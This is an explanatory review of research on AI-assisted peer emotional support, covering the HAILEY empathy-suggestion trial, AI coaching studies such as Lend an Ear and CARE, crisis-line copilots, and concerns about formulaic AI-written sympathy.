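# Does AI Help Strengthen or Erode Emotional Support Between People?

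## What is AI-mediated emotional support?

AI-mediated emotional support is comfort that one person gives another, usually in writing, with an AI system helping to shape the message. In a typical case, someone posts on a mental health forum that work has become unbearable. A stranger wants to answer but does not know how to word it, so a program suggests warmer wording or a complete reply, which the stranger sends. Unlike when a chatbot comforts its user directly, two people are still in contact. Researchers disagree about whether the machine-written words improve the support or make it less valuable.

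### Peer support and its shortcomings

Most of the research deals with peer support, in which a peer supporter, usually without clinical training, replies to a support seeker, someone in distress who asks for help. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) counted 10.9 million posts from seekers and 26.9 million responses on TalkLife, an online peer-support network, between May 2012 and June 2020. Reddit, a general discussion site, hosts communities for particular troubles. Its r/Anxiety had over 691,000 members in June 2024 (*ComViewer*, 2024), and r/SuicideWatch had over 516,000 in February 2025 (*Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation*, 2025). Rules vary by platform, and TalkLife bars discussion of suicide and directs people in crisis to helplines. Volunteer text lines, such as Crisis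 Text Line in the United States, serve people in crisis, who exchange live text messages with a volunteer, usually one with some training.

People turn to peers partly because other help is scarce. Sharma, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement Patterns of Peer-to-Peer Interactions on Mental Health Platforms*, note that most low- and middle-income countries have less than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, and that 60% of US counties have none. TalkLife lists long waits, high costs and stigma as obstacles its users face elsewhere. A forum is free, is open all night and does not require a real name.

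Li (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support*, cites studies linking online peer support to better wellbeing and a lower likelihood of suicidal thoughts. Li also compared 40 Chinese communities and found more informational and emotional support in forums, and more companionship in chat groups. Forums are also slower, which gives supporters time to work on a reply or ask an AI about it.

Many posts, however, get no reply. In the data that Sharma, Choudhury and colleagues collected up to January 2019, 32.43% of TalkLife threads (about two million) and 27.53% of threads in 55 Reddit mental health communities consisted of a single post. Some of the TalkLife threads will have been greetings or small talk, and the figures predate the spread of chatbots. More recent data from r/SuicideWatch show 149,144 comments on 59,607 posts between May 2023 and February 2024, an average of about 2.5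 per post, though many posts may still have received none.

Replies can also come late. *Developing a novel co‐produced methodology to understand ‘real‐world’ help‐seeking* reports that in 20 threads by young people who had experienced emotional abuse or neglect, the first peer response took anywhere from an hour to 22 days. Attention also doesn't reliably go to the posts that express distress. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 89,605 Reddit posts by 739 people who had disclosed a diagnosis. They tested 360 correlations between the posts' language and their scores, upvote ratios and comment counts, and nine remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

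People who don't respond to a post about distress may still care. *Understanding University Students' Experiences, Perceptions, and Attitudes Toward Peers* reports that 62 of 150 university students who had seen peers post about mental health problems on social networks did nothing, though some of the 62 were worried. Those students mostly knew the person posting, so the survey is only a rough guide to how strangers behave on a forum. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, cite earlier research on forums in which willing members held back because they could not find the words or feared doing harm.

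When people do reply, they often show little empathy. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) measures empathy on a scale with three parts. *Emotional reactions* convey warmth or concern ("I feel really sad for you"). *Interpretations* convey an understanding of what the seeker feels ("This must be terrifying"). *Explorations* ask about what the seeker has left unsaid ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Each part earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and bare advice such as "Try talking to friends" scores nothing. The researchers trained a classifier on about 10,000 hand-scored exchanges, then ran it over 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife. The average score was 1.09 out of 6. Supporters did not improve with experience. Their emotional reactions weakened by 36% over three years, and the other two parts hardly changed.

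*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical exchange. A seeker writes, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day," and a supporter answers, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." The answer is kind, but it would earn perhaps one point on the scale above. The supporter hints at concern but shows no understanding of what the seeker is going through and asks no questions. "Don't worry" might even seem dismissive.

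### What the AI does, from least to most

Researchers call the wider practice AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 article by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Gmail's ready-made replies fit this definition, but talking to Siri does not, because Siri does not stand in for another person. The article also proposes several dimensions for comparing such systems. The two that matter most here are magnitude, which is how much of the message the AI changes, and autonomy, which is how far it acts without the sender's supervision.

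**Coaching** is at the low end of both. The AI gives feedback that helps a supporter practise or improve, and the supporter does all the writing. *Helping the Helper* (2023) presents one such tool, CARE, for volunteer peer counsellors who work by text. Its rationale is that human supervisors are too few and too costly to train everyone. In an invented example, a new supporter practises on the job-stress post and types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." The AI comments that the reply names no feeling and that "Don't worry" closes the subject. The supporter tries again: "That sounds exhausting. Has something changed at work, or has it been building for a while?" No seeker reads either attempt. A week later, the supporter answers a real post about a stressful job without the AI. The seeker reads the supporter's own words and has no way of knowing about the practice session.

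Coaching of this sort falls strictly outside Hancock and colleagues' definition, since the AI doesn't write or change any message between two people. It belongs in the comparison because it aims at the same result. Advice during a live exchange is closely related. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) uses the term "AI-guided communication" for people who ask an AI what to address with someone and then phrase it themselves.

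**Suggested edits** bring the AI into the real conversation. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe HAILEY, a system in which the supporter can type a reply first and then click a prompt above the text box for help with it. In the job-stress exchange, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept, reword or ignore each suggestion. Accepting both leaves "I'm there for you" as the middle sentence of three, and the only one that the supporter wrote. The new opening would raise the empathy score because it names what the seeker is going through, whereas the question about the boss is closer to advice. The seeker sees a single message under one name, with no sign of which parts the AI suggested.

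In **drafting**, the AI writes the whole reply and the supporter edits, sends or rejects it. PeerPen, the prototype that Kim and colleagues built on a Reddit-like page, has one function that drafts a reply from the seeker's post alone and another that revises what the supporter has already written. Koko, a peer support service, tried AI-drafted replies on live users. For the job-stress post, a draft (also invented here) might read, "I'm sorry work has been weighing on you more every day. That kind of pressure wears people down. What has been the hardest part lately?" The supporter reads it, perhaps changes a word, and presses send, without ever writing "Don't worry! I'm there for you." The supporter still chooses whom to answer, judges the draft and takes responsibility for it. This arrangement, in which a person reviews what the AI proposes before it takes effect, is known as a human in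 the loop. The seeker sees a fluent, attentive reply under the supporter's name.

These categories overlap. A supporter who accepts an edit to every sentence has contributed about as little wording as one who approves a draft, and a supporter who discards a draft and starts again has used it mainly for ideas. The recipient can't tell from the text which kind of help the supporter used. Hancock and colleagues observe that senders commonly don't mention the AI's part and that recipients presumably take the message for the sender's own work. Telling the recipient, which researchers call disclosure, is a separate decision that a supporter or a platform can make with any kind of help.

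### Expressed and perceived empathy

Expressed empathy is the empathy that a rater or model finds in the text of a reply. Perceived empathy is the empathy that the recipient experiences, which researchers often measure by asking whether the person felt heard. The TalkLife average of 1.09 and the results of the HAILEY trial both measure expressed empathy. In the trial, supporters answered old posts from the TalkLife archive, and other TalkLife users and the classifier judged the answers. The researchers did not involve the people who wrote the posts, because asking people in distress to grade the comfort they receive carries ethical risks. They also note that psychotherapy research finds a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes. But that correlation comes largely from counsellors who find their own words, and it may not hold when software supplies the words.

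A rater and the person seeking support can judge the same reply differently. The rater can judge only whether "It must be a real struggle!" is a plausible thing to say to someone with a stressful job, while the seeker knows whether it is true. The seeker may be coping well with the job and struggling at home.

Claims of shared experience are a harder case. The 2020 scale gives full marks for interpretation to a supporter who mentions having anxiety attacks too, with no way to check whether this is true. One HAILEY participant complained that the suggestions would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". If a supporter accepts such a suggestion without having had a similar experience, the score rises even though the seeker has been told something false about the supporter.

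The study of young people's threads linked quick replies with feeling valued and less alone, but suggested that a rushed reply without empathy might discourage someone from asking again. Even crude platform measures such as likes and responses give conflicting results. On TalkLife, replies with strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes from seekers than replies with none, but 47% more responses. A question may be less pleasant to receive than sympathy and still keep the conversation going, so a single empathy score involves an unstated choice about what a reply should achieve.

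Seekers also form a view of where a message came from. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) argue in *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, that messages carry signals of effort, authorship and care as well as information. Those signals are not in the text that a classifier scores.

### Three positions

The argument that AI help strengthens support starts from the shortcomings above. If people stay silent because they cannot find the words, a tool that suggests an opening should produce more replies, and if their replies are thin, suggestions should improve them. Software can also reach millions of volunteers, which in-person training cannot. Supporters of this view can cite HAILEY, which raised expressed empathy in a randomised trial with 300 TalkLife users. They can add that a seeker whose post would otherwise have gone unanswered loses little if a machine helped phrase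 the reply.

The opposing view is that phrasing was never what mattered most. Kim and colleagues argue that peer support is valuable partly because someone chose to respond and put attention and effort into it. "Don't worry! I'm there for you" is clumsy, but it shows that a stranger took the time to write. A polished paragraph that took one click is weaker evidence that anybody cared, and once such paragraphs are common, even replies that people worked hard on may stop counting as evidence. In their 2021 paper, Sharma, Lin and colleagues also warned that a system that turned every response into something like "That must have been really hard for you" would strip replies of any connection to the particular seeker.

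The third view is that the answer depends on the form of help and on what the recipient knows. Vannoy and colleagues find mixed results for messages written with AI. Some studies show more cooperation and warmth, while in others the same kind of help makes the sender seem less sincere. The difference appears to depend on disclosure, on context, and on whether people judge a real exchange or an imagined one. Someone who holds this view might welcome a supporter who is coached by AI but object to one who approves its drafts without reading them. However, the seeker usually cannot tell from a finished message which kind of supporter sent it.

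## Do AI suggestions make supporters' replies more empathic?

The main evidence that AI suggestions make supporters' replies more empathic is a randomised trial of HAILEY by Sharma and colleagues. The gain was modest, and HAILEY's language model is now several generations old.

### How HAILEY works

HAILEY gives help only if the supporter clicks a prompt that reads, "Would you like some help with your response?" Supporters can click it at any point, even before they start typing. Clicking sends the post and any unfinished reply to a model called PARTNER.

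PARTNER is an adapted version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Sharma and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. The rule rewarded edits that made a reply more empathic without making it work less well in the conversation. For each edit, the model generates a sentence and a position for it.

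HAILEY shows its suggestions as buttons. *Insert* adds a sentence at a given place, and *Replace* swaps a weak sentence for a warmer one. In the job-stress exchange, the new opening was a *Replace* suggestion and the question about the boss was an *Insert* suggestion. A supporter who dislikes the suggestions can reload to get others, such as "I know how difficult things can be at work." They can also use only the idea behind a suggestion, or ask for more help with the revised reply.

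A filter searches posts and suggestions for phrases about suicide and self-harm. It keeps such posts from reaching PARTNER and recommends passing them to a therapist. The filter missed one post whose author had put spaces between the letters of "cut", and one suggestion that read "It's a bad face". Participants could flag anything unsuitable, and they flagged 2.9% of the 1,939 suggestions they requested, mostly for being irrelevant.

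### The 2021 trial

Between April and September 2021, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 people through ads on TalkLife and randomly assigned them to write with HAILEY (139 people) or without it (161). Everyone worked on a separate site that looked like TalkLife's chat, so no reply could reach a real person seeking support.

Both groups first received a short lesson on empathy, with definitions and examples. TalkLife supporters rarely get any training, and the researchers included the lesson to find out what live suggestions add beyond it. Each participant then answered ten old TalkLife posts, one at a time. The researchers had split 1,500 posts into 150 sets of ten, and both groups worked through the same sets. Replies averaged about 26 words.

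Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post, one from each group, and chose the more empathic reply. They preferred the reply written with HAILEY 46.87% of the time and the reply written without it 37.40% of the time, and called the remaining 15.73% a tie. Excluding ties, they preferred the reply written with HAILEY in 55.6% of comparisons.

The researchers also ran the replies through the empathy classifier described earlier, which scores them from 0 to 6. Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77, still less than a third of the available points, and the others averaged 1.48. The paper's headline figure of 19.6% is the 0.29-point difference divided by 1.48. The gain is about 5% of the full scale, equivalent to one reply in every three or four gaining a single point, for example by moving from no sign of understanding to a faint one.

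Replies written with HAILEY scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average than replies written without it (Cohen's d), a difference researchers usually call small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reply written with HAILEY would score higher than one written without it about 57% of the time. That is close to the 55.6% from the human judges, so both measures show an effect of similar size.

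There was also a large difference between supporters that the average doesn't show. After the session, the researchers asked participants whether they had found the replies hard to write.

| Participants | Score without HAILEY | Score with HAILEY | Rise | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% | 0.24 |
| Found replying hard | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% | 0.43 |
| Did not find it hard | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% | 0.15 |

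Without feedback from HAILEY, an AI tool, supporters who struggled to write supportive replies scored 0.35 points lower on empathy than those who did not, but with it the gap was 0.05 points. This fits what many willing supporters complain about, which is not knowing what to say. One participant wrote that the feedback gave them "a point to start my own response".

This result calls for some caution because the researchers asked about difficulty only after participants had written their replies, and having HAILEY may have changed who reported a struggle. Comparing participants by experience is more reliable, because the researchers asked about experience before the session began. Empathy scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY among the 95 people new to online peer support, and 12.5% higher among the more experienced.

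### Who used the suggestions

The researchers found clear patterns of use for 116 of the 139 people with HAILEY. Of these, 26 (22.4%) never asked for help, 7 (6.0%) asked on one post, 65 (56.0%) asked on several and 18 (15.5%) asked on all ten. Among the 65, 42 accepted suggestions by clicking the buttons, 12 reworked the ideas in their own words and 11 used none of the suggestions. Only three people asked for help every time and always used it. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that supporters did not rely too heavily on the AI, though a session of about 20 minutes leaves little time to form a habit.

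Participants who consulted HAILEY more often tended to write more empathic replies, and those who never consulted it averaged only 1.13. A lack of suggestions can't explain why they scored lower than the group without HAILEY, who averaged 1.48 in almost the same conditions. The participants who never consulted it were probably less interested in the task, as the researchers acknowledge, though the paper also suggests that they would have done better with help. Only the comparison between the two full groups is randomized. That comparison also counts the people who ignored HAILEY, so the effect on those who used it may well be larger than 0.29.

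### How far to trust the result

The trial measured expressed empathy, so it doesn't show how seekers would have felt about the replies. The researchers also excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, so the trial can't show whether suggestions help in the conversations where a poor reply could do the most damage.

The classifier is also a favorable test for PARTNER. It measures expressed empathy, which PARTNER was trained to raise, on the same scale the researchers had already used to show how well PARTNER works. A high score therefore partly confirms that the training succeeded. This makes the human preferences more important, and they are consistent with the classifier's scores.

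The statistics are somewhat weaker than they look. The published tests treat the 3,000 replies as independent, but each person wrote ten of them, and some people write more warmly than others. If a third of the variation in scores lay between people, a standard correction would halve the test statistics. The classifier result would fall from 5.46 to about 2.7, which is still clearly significant, and the human preference from 4.15 to about 2.1, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers also dropped anyone who quit partway through, so if the prompts annoyed some people enough to quit, the HAILEY group would have kept its more willing members.

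The lesson at the start may also have made replies more empathic. Sharma and colleagues found that the original TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11 on average, while participants without HAILEY scored 1.48. That gap of 0.37 is larger than the 0.29 that HAILEY added. The researchers think this makes their estimate conservative, since ordinary supporters start lower and have more to gain. That may be right. The gap also reflects a self-selected group whom the researchers had told to be empathic and, in some cases, paid, with a bonus for the two best performers. Still, a few minutes of instruction and a reminder to be kind could do about as much as the software.

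In a smaller side experiment, 30 people received only an automatic empathy score for their reply, with no suggested wording. Human judges and the classifier disagreed about whether the score helped, and participants found it harder to act on than suggested wording. Showing people a warmer sentence seems to be more useful than telling them their reply lacks empathy.

### Later trials of live suggestions

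HAILEY's participants could take their time, because nobody was waiting. In a live chat, a supporter has to read the seeker's message, the suggestion and their own half-written reply at once. CARE's researchers tested their tool for volunteer counsellors in live chats with and without AI help, but they played the seekers themselves, using scripts adapted from conversations on 7 Cups, another peer-support site. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), a language model played a distressed client. Twelve trained peer supporters chatted with it while the system offered three categories of suggestion, and six mental health professionals later reviewed recordings. The professionals saw promise in the tool for training, but repeatedly found that supporters had missed signs of distress or given advice too early. Since every supporter had the suggestions, the study can't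 show whether these made the replies better or worse, only that they didn't prevent basic errors of judgement.

Two studies took place at real helplines. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The tool searched 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated well, found the moments most like the current one, and showed the counsellor what a colleague had said then, without generating any new text. The researchers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would have to reply in their own words.

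The 27 counsellors with the tool rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.54 out of 10, and the 21 without it rated theirs at 7.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The researchers had planned for 74 people, and the trial had too few to detect a small effect. Poor timing may explain why the tool made little difference. Usage records show that counsellors often opened it after they had already answered, or while the help-seeker was still typing. Of the 180 uses that the researchers could analyse, 64 came at a sensible moment in a relevant situation, and in 53 of these the tool offered something useful. Salmi and colleagues did not measure empathy or ask help-seekers how the conversation had felt.

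The most recent and largest study, *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), followed a "copilot" on a WhatsApp crisis line in India, where 108 counsellors used it in sending 94,209 messages over seven months. The copilot goes further than HAILEY because it drafts the whole message. The counsellors also differ from TalkLife's volunteers, since most of those surveyed had postgraduate degrees in psychology. Of 56 survey respondents, 98.2% called the copilot helpful, and the benefit they volunteered most often was its empathic wording. One said that they sometimes rush and forget the empathy, and that the copilot "reminds me to bring in that empathy".

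Pham and colleagues used a language model to classify counsellors' edits to AI drafts in 27,778 messages, after excluding the 70.5% of messages for which the counsellor had rejected the draft or changed almost nothing. Counsellors removed a question in 55.0% of the edited messages and an expression of empathy in 33.5%, but added empathy in only 7.5%. Some counsellors cut early questions to build rapport and let the client lead.

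Many of these edits would lower the score on the scale used to judge HAILEY, which rewards both questions and expressions of concern. The counsellors were trained and could see the rest of the conversation, so it seems more likely that a reply can contain too much of what the scale counts as empathy than that they were making good drafts worse. If so, a higher score is more convincing evidence of improvement when supporters start near 1 point, as TalkLife's do, than when a modern model has already filled the message with sympathy.

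Pham and colleagues did not measure how clients fared. They mention, without a reference, earlier work at the same line in which counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of quality. Of these trials, only Koko's randomly gave some supporters AI help and then asked the distressed person whether the reply made them feel understood.

The closest thing to that experiment comes from outside emotional support. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers put people into groups of five on a simulated discussion site and gave some groups one of four kinds of AI help. Participants rated the replies they received to their own comments. Three kinds of help significantly lowered those ratings. The fourth, AI suggestions, led to slightly higher ratings than in groups without AI, but the evidence for that increase was weak. An argument on a discussion site is very different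 from a post about despair, but the result suggests that AI suggestions don't necessarily make replies seem worse to the people who receive them.

Such a trial is ethically difficult but possible. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 patients in an online therapy programme to receive either human feedback or AI-written feedback that a psychologist had checked. But a peer-support platform has fewer professionals available to check replies.

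### Why current models should help more

Language models can now write sympathetic messages that people often prefer to human ones. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht tested this in four experiments with 556 participants (*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 2025). They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. Participants read each account with one reply from each source, rated both replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

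In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the volunteers' 3.47. Participants chose GPT-4's reply about 74% of the time when they did not know which reply was which, and 62% of the time when the replies were labelled. GPT-4 did better on unhappy accounts than on happy ones. In the fourth experiment, participants rated GPT-4's labelled replies as more understanding, validating and caring than the human replies, with the widest gap on caring.

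This is weaker evidence than a comparison of AI with experts in general. Only five crisis responders supplied replies, and their organisation trains them to help by telephone, where tone of voice matters a great deal. They also did no better than five members of the public whom the researchers had selected from ten for their compassionate writing. The raters were onlookers, as in the HAILEY trial. Still, a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues found AI ahead in all 19 comparisons it examined. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which dealt with verbal harassment, participants rated AI replies above those of both experts and non-experts. The widest gap, about one standard deviation over the experts, was on action orientation, or how much a reply helped the reader do something about the situation.

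Supporters with a better model won't necessarily write replies as good as the model's own. HAILEY's supporters ignored many suggestions, and the Dutch counsellors asked for them too late. Pham and colleagues cite some research in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, and other research in which they did better than either people or AI alone. But supporters should still get some of the benefit of a better model. The HAILEY trial found an improvement with suggestions from GPT-2, and a supporter stuck on the first sentence would now get a better suggestion. Kim and colleagues found that people using their PeerPen prototype felt less burdened by the writing.

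### The same reply, again and again

Part of AI's advantage comes from following a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten tactics that people use in supportive messages, such as paraphrasing what the seeker said, validating a feeling, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. They labelled each tactic in a reply with a letter, so a reply that paraphrases, validates, paraphrases again and then advises becomes PVPA. They could then search thousands of replies for recurring sequences.

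Replies often followed the same sequence. They sometimes opened with an expression of feeling, then paraphrased and validated, in any order and any number of times. Some added encouragement before moving on to advice and information. For example, an invented reply to the job-stress post might read, "I'm so sorry to hear that. It sounds like work gets heavier every day, and anyone would feel worn down. It might help to write down what drains you most." Longer replies repeated the pattern with more reassurance and advice.

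In the first study, the full version of this template matched between 83% and 90% of replies from three models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and accounted for most of the text in those replies. It matched 40% of replies by freelance writers with a background in psychology. The researchers had built the template from these same replies, which could have inflated the figures, so they also tested it on a new set. It matched 60% to 83% of replies from three newer models and 6.4% of the top-rated Reddit comments on the same posts. The comparison with the freelancers is fairer, because the Reddit commenters had not been commissioned to write replies. In that comparison, the models were at least twice as likely to follow the pattern.

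Newer models may be moving away from this pattern. The match for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 90% to 60% between versions, but Meta's Llama barely changed, and none of the six models is among today's best. Instructions also matter. The models in the first study rarely asked questions, while the Indian copilot asked so many that removing them was the counsellors' most common edit. Counsellors still mentioned repetitive replies more often than any other limitation.

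The formula probably works because paraphrasing shows that someone has taken in the problem, and validation reassures the seeker that the feeling is reasonable. Raters in the first study scored the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and the freelancers' replies 3.71. But raters in the blind experiments saw only a handful of replies, too few to tire of the formula, whereas a regular on a support forum might read hundreds. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern after repeated contact, and worry that people may also begin to expect it from one another.

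The risk that supporters' replies will follow a template depends on the kind of AI help they get. HAILEY suggests a sentence or two for a reply of about 26 words, which leaves little room for a template. A full draft can follow the whole template, and the recipient gets it if the supporter approves the draft unchanged. Practicing with AI may avoid the problem altogether. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that AI coaching improved people's messages without making them more alike.

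The template also leaves out shared experience, which peers are well placed to offer. In the second study, 68.2% of the Reddit comments mentioned a similar experience in the commenter's own life. The figure was 17.2% among the freelancers in the first study, and the models in that study never mentioned one. It is appropriate for a model not to, because it has no such experience to report. But this means that a sentence like "I left a job like that two years ago, and it took me months to stop dreading Mondays" has to come from the supporter, who may not think to add it to a draft that already seems finished.

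## Do supporters learn from AI coaching, or come to rely on it?

In two randomised experiments, people wrote more empathic replies to a simulated person after a few minutes of feedback from an AI coach. The participants wrote every word themselves, but neither experiment followed them beyond a single session. There is less evidence about live help, where an AI suggests or drafts words during a real conversation. Counsellors who use it report learning from it and also worry about losing their skills, but nobody has yet measured either effect.

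### The Lend an Ear experiment

Kumar and colleagues built Lend an Ear, a website where people practise comforting someone by text, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing one of five characters. Three have trouble at work (a lost job, a missed promotion, a lack of recognition), one has a parent with cancer and one is grieving for a parent. The researchers recruited 968 American adults, who each had three conversations of about four minutes, or 2,904 conversations in all.

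The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One got no training, one watched two videos by a communication expert (35 and 57 seconds long), one received feedback from an AI coach after the first and second conversations, and one got both the videos and the coach. The coach, also GPT-4o, read the conversation and wrote about 120 words on how to do better, and participants could ask it questions. About a third of its sentences recommended validating feelings, and a quarter discouraged giving advice. The feedback came between conversations, so participants had no help while writing.

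GPT-4o then scored each conversation on six behaviours. The overall score adds the scores for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding, then subtracts those for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions. The researchers also worked out how much a person's score varies by chance between conversations, and counted someone as "reliably" better or worse only if their score changed by more than that.

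| Training | Effect on overall score | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 0.55 SD | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 SD | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 SD | 26.3% | 0.4% |

An effect of about one standard deviation (SD) is large for such brief training. It amounts to 2.9 points on a scale from −12 to 12. Participants' scores before training had an SD of 4.1 points, so the gain is closer to 0.7 SD when measured against that initial spread. Most coached participants did not improve reliably, but four-minute chats are noisy and the test for reliable improvement is strict, so some may have learned something it couldn't detect.

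The coach improved all six behaviours. Its effects on the three good ones ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 SD, about two to three times those of the videos. The videos reduced unsolicited advice about as much as the coach did (−0.56 SD against −0.57). A video of about a minute and a half seems to be enough to teach people not to rush into advice, but people apparently learn to draw someone out more easily from feedback on their own conversation.

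The main weakness is that GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the results, using the same framework for coaching and scoring. Participants may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. Readers picked the conversation with the higher score 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, and 93% when they differed by ten. This supports the scoring, at least as far as onlookers can judge. The researchers estimate that readers would prefer a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the paper's fitted curve gives about 58% for a 2.9-point gap. That is close to the 55.6% preference for replies written with HAILEY.

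The scoring also fits peer support imperfectly, because it counts talking about oneself as a fault when shared experience is one of the main things a peer can offer. The coach made people talk about themselves slightly less. A coach for a peer forum would need to distinguish mentioning a similar experience from taking over the conversation.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Before their first conversation, participants filled in questionnaires about how empathic they are in general. Their answers barely predicted how they would write, explaining between 0% and 0.4% of the variation in scores.

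Participants were also poor judges of their own conversations. While 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", GPT-4o rated 9% as having done so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. People who rated themselves highly did hardly any better than those who didn't. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone and assume it shows.

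This finding is central to the argument for coaching. If supporters already care but lack the words, a coach helps them say what they mean without making their replies false. Doctors are similarly taught how to deliver bad news, and this doesn't make people doubt their concern. The quick gains fit this account, since people can learn to ask an open question in 20 minutes but probably can't become more caring in that time.

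The finding does not show that the participants cared, though. If feeling and wording are unrelated, coaching could improve an indifferent person's replies as easily as a concerned person's, and a reader could not tell the two apart. Kumar and colleagues accept that the technique still needs "sincere intent", which they did not measure. The weak link between feeling and wording could also come from the measures. People can describe their own empathy only roughly, and the participants, who earned about $4 each, may not have felt much for a character played by a model.

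The result makes wording a less reliable sign of how much a peer supporter cares. Someone who writes "Don't worry! I'm there for you" may be deeply concerned, and someone who writes a well-phrased reply may not be. On a forum, choosing to reply instead of scrolling past is also a sign of care. That remains true with AI coaching, because the supporter still has to decide to reply and then write the reply.

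### Did coached people start to sound like the coach?

The coach offered example phrases, such as "What has been the hardest part for you so far?", but participants used a whole recommended phrase in only 1.3% of conversations after coaching alone. They reused at least three consecutive words in 26% of these conversations, though many of these overlaps were everyday phrases such as "it sounds like".

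The researchers also scored how different each message was from the most similar message another participant wrote in the same situation. Median scores in every group and every conversation fell between 0.40 and 0.44. When four AI models played the supporter, they averaged only 0.18 to 0.20, so their replies were much more alike than people's. By the third conversation, messages from participants who had both the coach and the videos had become slightly more alike, but the drop of 0.024 was much smaller than the gap between people and models. Messages from participants who had only the coach did not become measurably more alike.

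Two further checks supported this. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in AI replies did not become more common with coaching. A commercial AI detector flagged 6% of coached participants' conversations and 14% of untrained participants' conversations, but with 50 conversations per group, that is a difference of only four conversations.

Supporters who keep practising for a high score may become more alike than two rounds of feedback could show, because the scoring rewards a particular style. Even before training, the top-scoring tenth of conversations were more alike than a random selection.

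### CARE and the trouble with practising alone

Lend an Ear's untrained group barely changed, which suggests that practice alone teaches little. A trial of CARE found that practice alone can even do harm. The trial, reported in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer version of the tool, with simulated clients, on 94 novices in the United States and Britain who had less than a year of counselling experience.

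Each novice joined a 75-minute video call, read a short tutorial and then chatted by text with three simulated clients, for 10, 20 and 10 minutes. The clients were a man who was lonely after the holidays, a veteran trying to see his children again, and a young adult with low self-esteem. The researchers randomly chose which novices got AI feedback during the middle conversation. The feedback came from a Llama 2 model trained on comments written with the help of therapy supervisors. After each of the novice's replies, it pointed out what was good or what to improve, explained why and offered an alternative.

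The researchers compared the first and last conversations, in which nobody had feedback. Software classified every reply. The table shows the change in the share of replies that used each skill well or, in the case of suggestions, the share that made them badly. A "reflection" means restating to clients what they have said.

| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
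|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (used well) | −9.6 points (d = −0.52) | +5.4 points (d = 0.23) | d = 0.72 |
| Reflections (used well) | +1.4 points (d = 0.18) | +3.7 points (d = 0.32) | d = 0.20 |
| Questions (used well) | +2.4 points (d = 0.12) | +6.6 points (d = 0.36) | d = 0.22 |
| Suggestions (used badly) | −5.9 points (d = −0.39) | −5.5 points (d = −0.28) | d = 0.02 |

Only the difference in empathy is statistically significant. About two-thirds of that 15-point difference comes from the decline in the group that practised alone, and the improvement in the group with feedback could be due to chance. So the trial gives good evidence that feedback prevented a decline in empathy, but weaker evidence that it improved empathy.

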